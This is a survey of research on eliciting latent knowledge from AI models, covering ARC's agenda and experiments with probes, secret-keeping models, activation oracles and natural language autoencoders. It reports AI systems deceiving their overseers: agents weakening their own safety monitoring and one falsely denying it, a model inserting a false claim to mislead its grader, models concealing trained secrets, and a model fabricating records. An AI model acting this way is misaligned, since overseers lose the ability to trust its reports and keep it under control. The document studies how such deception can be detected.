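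None of this yet gives the SmartVault's owner an honest answer. Anomaly detection is an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner", according to the same 2026 account. The plan also needs a definition of the behavior to reward, which the researcher describing the plan calls its most neglected part. ARC's candidate definition is still the one it had in 2021, which is to reward an AI for keeping its user safe and leaving hard questions to the user's future self. ARC has done little recent work on this definition and doesn't expect to be able to test it for years. The scheme meant to make narrow answers sufficient has therefore advanced much less than the mathematics.

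In *returning to arc*, Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every surprising regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found an explanation eventually, whether for bouncing billiard balls or for prime numbers. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the thing it explains. He thinks the chance of this is below 50%. At present, the only way to find out how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of math problem is to run it.

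*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes an argument that a suitable objective should exist for training to find these explanations. Ordinary training chooses among possible networks by how well they fit the data, and networks trained this way do learn to combine facts like "apples fall" and "pears fall" into a theory, though one could have objected that the process had no way to determine when to combine them. This makes the hope of finding such an objective less strange, but a network's success is easy to measure on new data, whereas it's still unclear how to score an explanation.

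Christiano also expects explanations to help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, which is close to ELK's original aim. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

### Does this work reach the hard part?

People who are generally optimistic about alignment may doubt that ELK needs a worst-case solution. ARC says that some of them expect training on easy questions to produce honest answers to hard ones, while others expect to rely on weaker AI systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, until those systems help solve alignment. ARC replies that nobody it has talked to would be content if the problem turned out to be real and stayed unsolved.

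Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have also doubted the work. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed nearly the same counterexample years before ARC's report. Christiano and colleagues say he was tentatively optimistic about handling it in the machine learning of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI, because a person provides the labels and the best possible way to predict them will always involve modeling that person, including any mistakes they make.

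ARC thinks people can keep such mistakes very rare. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. With a billion examples, the rate would have to be about 1 in a billion. ARC thinks even that is possible if AI critics point out how a person might be wrong and people leave doubtful cases unlabeled. Narrow elicitation has an advantage here because people can be confident about plain questions much more often than about questions of value. But ARC's reply also depends on a penalty that favors the honest reporter when the labels are perfect, and ARC never found one that works in the worst case.

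Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, raised a broader doubt in two posts in 2022. He argued that an AI's abilities may at some point extend far beyond the situations it was trained in, while its good behavior does not. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. He thought most alignment plans, including several he reviewed alongside ELK, failed to address this problem. On this view, an honest reporter could help developers reward the right things, but the AI could still pursue something else once it is capable enough.

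ARC had already conceded part of this, since even with a perfect set of scores, an AI might behave well only until it had a chance to seize power. But the human simulator also behaves well in training and then fails to do so elsewhere. Anyone who could reliably prevent that would have learned something about the problem Soares describes, even if the reporter answered only plain questions about a diamond. The same method might still fail on an AI with goals of its own, which may be actively looking for ways around it.

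ARC's current plan addresses Soares's argument more directly than its 2021 methods did. Christiano argues that if developers understood why a model's answers are accurate in training, they could predict when the answers would stop being accurate. For example, they might discover that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. This depends on the bet that he considers more likely to fail than succeed. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

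## What experiments on language models and other systems show

In theoretical work, ARC can assume what the predictor knows, but researchers who experiment on real models have to establish it. A fair test of narrow elicitation needs a plain question, an answer that the experimenters know but the method has no access to, and evidence that the model knows the answer too. Experimenters usually get that evidence by showing that the same model answers correctly, or acts on the answer, under other conditions.

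### When nobody can label the cases that matter

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting a language model to sort true statements from false ones without human labels for those statements. Some methods learn from easier questions that people can label, as ARC first planned to do for the SmartVault. Others use no labels and look for answers that are consistent with each other. Many of the methods train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

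The researchers used the right answers to score the methods and also to train probes, to see how well any probe could do. If a probe trained with labels succeeds where one trained without them fails, the information was available in the model and training without labels failed to find it. All the questions came from three settings they thought real tasks would resemble, and no method did reliably well in any of them.

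Researchers tested elicitation methods in a setting where something other than truth is more prominent. They showed models a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, and added a line saying that a professor favored one of the answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked whether real political statements were factually correct. For every method except one family of ensembles, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

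The professor's opinion makes the method act somewhat like a human simulator, in that it reports what somebody believes. In ARC's argument, the labels come from people, so imitating people fits the labels perfectly. Here nobody labeled the problems, but the method still found a person's opinion instead of the truth because the opinion was easier to find.

Another difficulty is that the cases people most want to detect may be rare. The researchers used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, and scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. That method, which was trained on an unrelated set of easy questions, scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. The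 smaller model could reach 0.75 when half of the training examples were malicious. The SmartVault's owner could not ensure that balance, because nobody knows which recordings show an undetected theft.

The remaining setting mixes math solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in the middle. Let *G* be the scores for math and *P* the scores for politics. Canavan and colleagues measured

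relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(mean of *G* − mean of *P*)²].

Suppose a method scores equal numbers of correct and incorrect math solutions, giving every correct one a 1 and every incorrect one a 0. Its relative confidence is 100 percent if it gives every political claim 0.5, and 50 percent if it gives half of the political claims 1 and the other half 0. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but no method reached 60 percent relative confidence. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, mentions one method that marked all the liberal answers as correct.

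ARC can leave value judgments out of narrow elicitation because a person chooses the questions. But if a reporter answers a question about gun law in the same tone as an arithmetic question, a person who asks for a value judgment by mistake gets no warning that the question belongs to ambitious elicitation.

The researchers tried two remedies: combining labeled easy questions with unsupervised training, and pooling many probes. Each helped in some cases, but not reliably. The tests left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, and the mixture of sums and politics was so artificial that some methods just learned to tell the two apart. Still, the researchers could detect all these failures only because they had the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody has the answers, a method could fail unnoticed until the result was catastrophic.

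### Why earlier results looked better

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, was the best-known early attempt to find latent knowledge without labels. It shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub> that make

(*p*<sub>+</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>−</sub>))² + min(*p*<sub>+</sub>, *p*<sub>−</sub>)²

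as small as possible. The first term wants the probabilities to add up to one, and the second wants the probe to commit itself. Truth has both properties, and the method did better than simply asking the model on a collection of ten datasets. But "a character in the prompt agrees with this answer" has them too. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the probe could learn the character's opinion instead.

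In the same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues made "quirky" models, trained to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. The same model answered correctly without Bob, so it probably still had the right answer when his name appeared. Their best probe recovered 89 percent of the difference in performance between the two conditions, and 75 percent on questions harder than its training examples. This was a success for the narrow aim, but the probe used correct labels, and a keyword that switches on wrong answers may leave the right ones easy to find. The later results with the professor and the political statements are less encouraging for probes that have to find truth when other features are more prominent.

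Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results than contrast-consistent search with a method that labels a whole dataset at once. It searches for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is an example and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> its label, the search looks for a high value of

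α × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log P(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. Calling two different answers to the same sum correct would count as a contradiction. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels that the search has found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterwards.

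| Question | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues' method | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

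The reference labels in the third row are one person's judgments for each pair of replies, and in the other rows they are the true answers. Training on true labels shows roughly what the model can do, but fine-tuning can also teach it something, so this is weaker evidence of prior knowledge than Mallen's. The results were good enough to make the researchers suspicious, so they reran the work from a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated it with separate code.

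The blog posts come closest to ARC's problem, because the model answers the question better than the people who might label the posts. Five annotators got 60 percent right on a sample of the test posts. A reporter that imitated them would have been wrong about as often, while using the model's own labels raised accuracy to about 80 percent. The annotators found the posts hard to judge, but nobody had tried to fool them with anything like a perfect fake camera feed.

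The question in the third row isn't narrow, since people can know everything about two replies and still prefer different ones. The test uses a vote among four people as the correct answer, so a high score means agreement with popular taste. The same is true of the researchers' largest trial, in which they trained a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. Another model rated it level on average with an assistant trained on human labels, scoring it higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

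Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method could not do. They defined good poems as those that mention the sun but did not tell the model, and the method did no better than guessing. The method finds whatever concept is already the model's natural reading of the question. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the method often works. Labels that are jointly likely under a pretrained model have a short description by that model's standards, and preferring them protects against overfitting much as a regularizer does. The paper also classes the whole pipeline as semi-supervised once pretraining is included. This matters because a widely shared human error may be as coherent as the truth to a model that has learned mostly from human writing.

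### Models that keep a secret

The clearest evidence that a model knows a fact comes from experiments that deliberately train the fact into it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact but deny or conceal it when asked.

| The secret | How the researchers checked that the model used it |
|---|---|
| A word that the model hints at but never says | When they let it give hints for any word, it tended to choose the secret one |
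| A coded instruction in the prompt | It followed coded instructions that were not in its training data |
| Whether the user is a man or a woman | It chose answers suited to that gender when the question gave no clue |

On these checks, the trained models did about as well as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt, and far better than one that did not. All three secrets are narrow. For example, everybody understands the question "Am I a woman?", and the researchers had fixed the answer in advance.

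A smaller model then acted as an auditor and used various tools to guess the secret. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the most effective tools used only ordinary text and got the audited model to leave the role in which it had learned to hide the secret. These tools succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender, but almost no tool worked on the secret word. Tools that read activations also helped, but less.

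The researchers give a plausible reason why those tools are weak. A model can refuse to answer without using the secret at that moment, and its activations may then contain little information about it. One of ARC's signs of knowledge is that the relevant feature helps the model in the particular case, and by that standard some of these refusals are poor tests of a reporter. In the SmartVault, by contrast, the predictor has to keep track of the theft to forecast the video.

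Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. An earlier proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), reported success with a single secret word, both with and without access to the model's internals. While preparing the larger study, Cywiński and colleagues noticed that training on a small set of examples about one secret had biased the activations toward it, which made activation-reading tools look unrealistically good. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. A secret that a model learned gradually, over long and varied training, might be more spread out and even harder to read.

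### Models that read other models

In a different line of work, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025, *Activation Oracles*) built something very close to ARC's reporter. They trained language models to take another model's activations and a plain-English question as input, and to answer the question. The training used about a million examples, including questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict nearby words. For every example, the researchers could get the right answer from the text.

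They then tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models, whose activations had not been used in training. The oracles identified the coded instruction 59 percent of the time and the secret word 21 percent of the time. The best earlier methods for reading a model's internals scored 52 and 4 percent.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as a favorite food. The models could state more than 80 percent of these facts in answer to open-ended questions, so they knew them in an ordinary sense. An oracle that saw only the activations for a person's name got about 14 percent right with the open models and 35 percent with Claude Haiku 3.5. But the models' own accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers turned the same questions into yes-or-no form. This makes it hard to say that an oracle failed to report what a model "knew",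 because the model's own answers depended so much on the wording.

Oracles are also not trained to express doubt, and they often guess when they should not answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of their free-form answers were too generic to check.

A more serious worry is that an oracle may report only what could be inferred from the text. It could reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer using general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by withholding the activations, and on some tasks the answers were no worse. ARC had described the same difficulty: if the training answers all come from the text, an oracle that reads the activations and one that guesses from the text can both fit them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*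 (2026) argues that examining a model's activations can be more informative than reading its transcript only when the activations support a conclusion that the input does not, such as a secret the model learned in training. Tests on models that keep secrets meet this condition, but many other tests do not.

### Learning to describe activations without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to do without known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation *h* into a short text, a second model turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*, and training rewards the pair for making ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The second model receives only the text, so the text has to carry the information needed to reconstruct *h*. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

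People do not label the explanations, so training does not reward imitating a human judge. It also does not directly reward truth or readability. The researchers first train both models on summaries written by another AI, which keeps the explanations in English. The explanations still make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and they are more reliable about themes than details. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that the passage never mentioned.

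One of their cases resembles ARC's question about why a scene looks normal. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the result of a sum and told it to use a calculator tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this. The user therefore got the right answer but a false impression of where it came from. Asking "Did the tool return 491?" would have revealed this, but asking "Is the answer 491?" would not.

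The researchers also asked whether a model thinks it is being tested. They couldn't check the answer directly, so they changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker. They read explanations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any of the 50 mentioned a test. The explanations mentioned testing in 4 percent of a set of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model itself never mentioned testing. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the percentage. On one evaluation, however, the explanations mentioned testing less often than the model did openly, so the percentages can be used to compare conditions but don't measure how sure the model is.

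In a further trial, an auditing agent had to find the cause of strange behavior in a model that the researchers had trained on an invented scientific paper about biases in AI training. Agents given these explanations could find it without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. But the describing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also been trained on the invented paper, and some of what it reported may have been its own knowledge. A version that read a later layer of the network did not mention the underlying idea.

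Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a prose excerpt, and the native language of an essay's author. It judged more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text, under nearly all of 32 wordings of the question. This is good evidence of latent knowledge, since the model's activations contained information that asking did not bring out. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the same questions would reveal little about latent knowledge in a stronger model.

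The researchers also gave the small model 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete, and kept the ones where it invented the missing record and did not admit it. Some of the descriptions revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records". The same check flagged only about 1 percent of honest transcripts. Whether the model looked something up is as straightforward a question as the one about the diamond.

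The method was less useful for questions about causes. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, tested whether it would have answered correctly without the hint, and then checked whether the descriptions revealed the hint's influence. Neither longer training nor a better recipe improved the result. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, and ARC's remedy for manipulation requires that information.

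Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training can also make the descriptions worse at revealing the period of a text, even while the reconstruction of activations keeps improving. This is presumably because details that help an auditor don't always help reconstruct an activation. To reduce false claims, they had another AI reward statements it could verify and penalize ones it could refute. It neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's own thoughts, which it could not check. The descriptions did become more accurate about the text, but a person could already have checked those claims.

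It is also unclear how well a reader works after the model changes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing readers to twelve models that had since learned to hide a word, and the explanations named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. That is enough to catch a secret if someone reads the explanations at many positions and knows what kind of secret to look for.

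### A false answer outside the laboratory

In these experiments, the researchers set up the concealment or waited for it. OpenAI encountered a case in its own operations. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company described two incidents in October in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents later falsely denied it.

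Whether an agent weakened the monitoring is a narrow question with a clear answer, but the incident doesn't settle whether the agent knew that answer when it spoke. An agent that has lost track of an earlier step in a long task can deny it falsely but sincerely. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, and said that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI could contradict the denial because it had other evidence, while ELK is about cases where there is no such evidence.

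Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a smaller example with more evidence about the model's state. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. The explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. This suggests that the model knew the line was false, although the explanations can be wrong.

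### Teaching people what a machine has learned

None of this tests whether a model can give people a concept they lack, which is one of the demands of ambitious elicitation. Lisa Schut and colleagues explored this in chess with AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they searched its internal representations for patterns that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept the patterns that a weaker network could learn from examples and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

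Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time. AlphaZero's wins were strong evidence that it had useful knowledge. The researchers scored the grandmasters by comparing their moves with AlphaZero's, so they could check whether the teaching had worked without first putting the concepts into words.

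This is the best direct evidence that people can acquire a concept from a machine, though the study had only four players and some of their gain may have come from practice. The researchers discarded patterns that another network could not learn, so the study shows that some of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable but does not show how many are not. The grandmasters and AlphaZero also shared a board, the rules and the goal of checkmate. An owner who wanted to understand a strange plan for the vault might have less in common with the predictor.

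In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed that people should coin words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that they want machines to grasp precisely. They demonstrated this by teaching a model new words that controlled the length and variety of its answers. Those are familiar human concepts, so the demonstration did not cover the harder task of teaching people a machine's concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and others asked models to explain such new words in ordinary language, and tested each explanation by giving it to the model in place of the word. Some substitutes worked on the model although people could see no connection with the intended meaning, so an explanation can pass this test without teaching people what the word means.

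Elicitation goes further in mathematics, because people can check a result however it was produced. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the network with the smallest total weight that connects a set of points. The method uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that an AI had generated the main ideas and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

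In that case, checking the proof established that the method works, whether or not the AI was honest or had any view of its own. Simplifying the proof gave people an idea they could reuse, which is closer to the goal of ambitious elicitation. A computer can do the checking by itself. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how well algorithms can approximate solutions, came with a version for the proof checker Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson relays the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Someone could rely on the theorem without ever learning that construction.

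The comparison with the vault fails at the first of these steps. Mathematicians can trust a proof from an untrusted source because both sides share the language of the statement, the rules and every step. The claims "the diamond is still in the room" and "this plan would be good for you" have no proof of that kind.

### What the experimenters already knew

Researchers can score a method only if someone knows the answer, and this limits the narrow experiments in particular. They plant a secret, use a dataset with an answer key, or ask about something that people could work out with more effort. ARC worries about facts that people would miss even after careful checking. An experiment can imitate this situation by hiding the answers from the method, and the blog posts do this rather well, but a method that recovers facts its designers could look up may still miss the facts ARC worries about.

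Language models also differ from ARC's predictor. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which words such as "stolen", "room" and "diamond" are common, so their activations probably contain something that matches those words. The reporter's translation may then be short, in which case the counterexample where it becomes longer than a whole model of human reasoning does not arise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot express it in language. They do not know how common this is, and a reader that can only produce fluent English would be a poor tool for finding out.

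AlphaZero did not learn from human games, which makes it a better test of a foreign ontology, but a chessboard leaves little room for one. ARC's Game of Life world would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could train a predictor on the cells, show the labelers only the total count in each large square, and ask the reporter where the gliders are. The researchers could check the answer against the cells, while the labelers could be wrong in the way that ARC fears. By making the objects larger and the predictor bigger, the researchers could also test whether the honest reporter loses to the one that imitates the labelers, and at what size.
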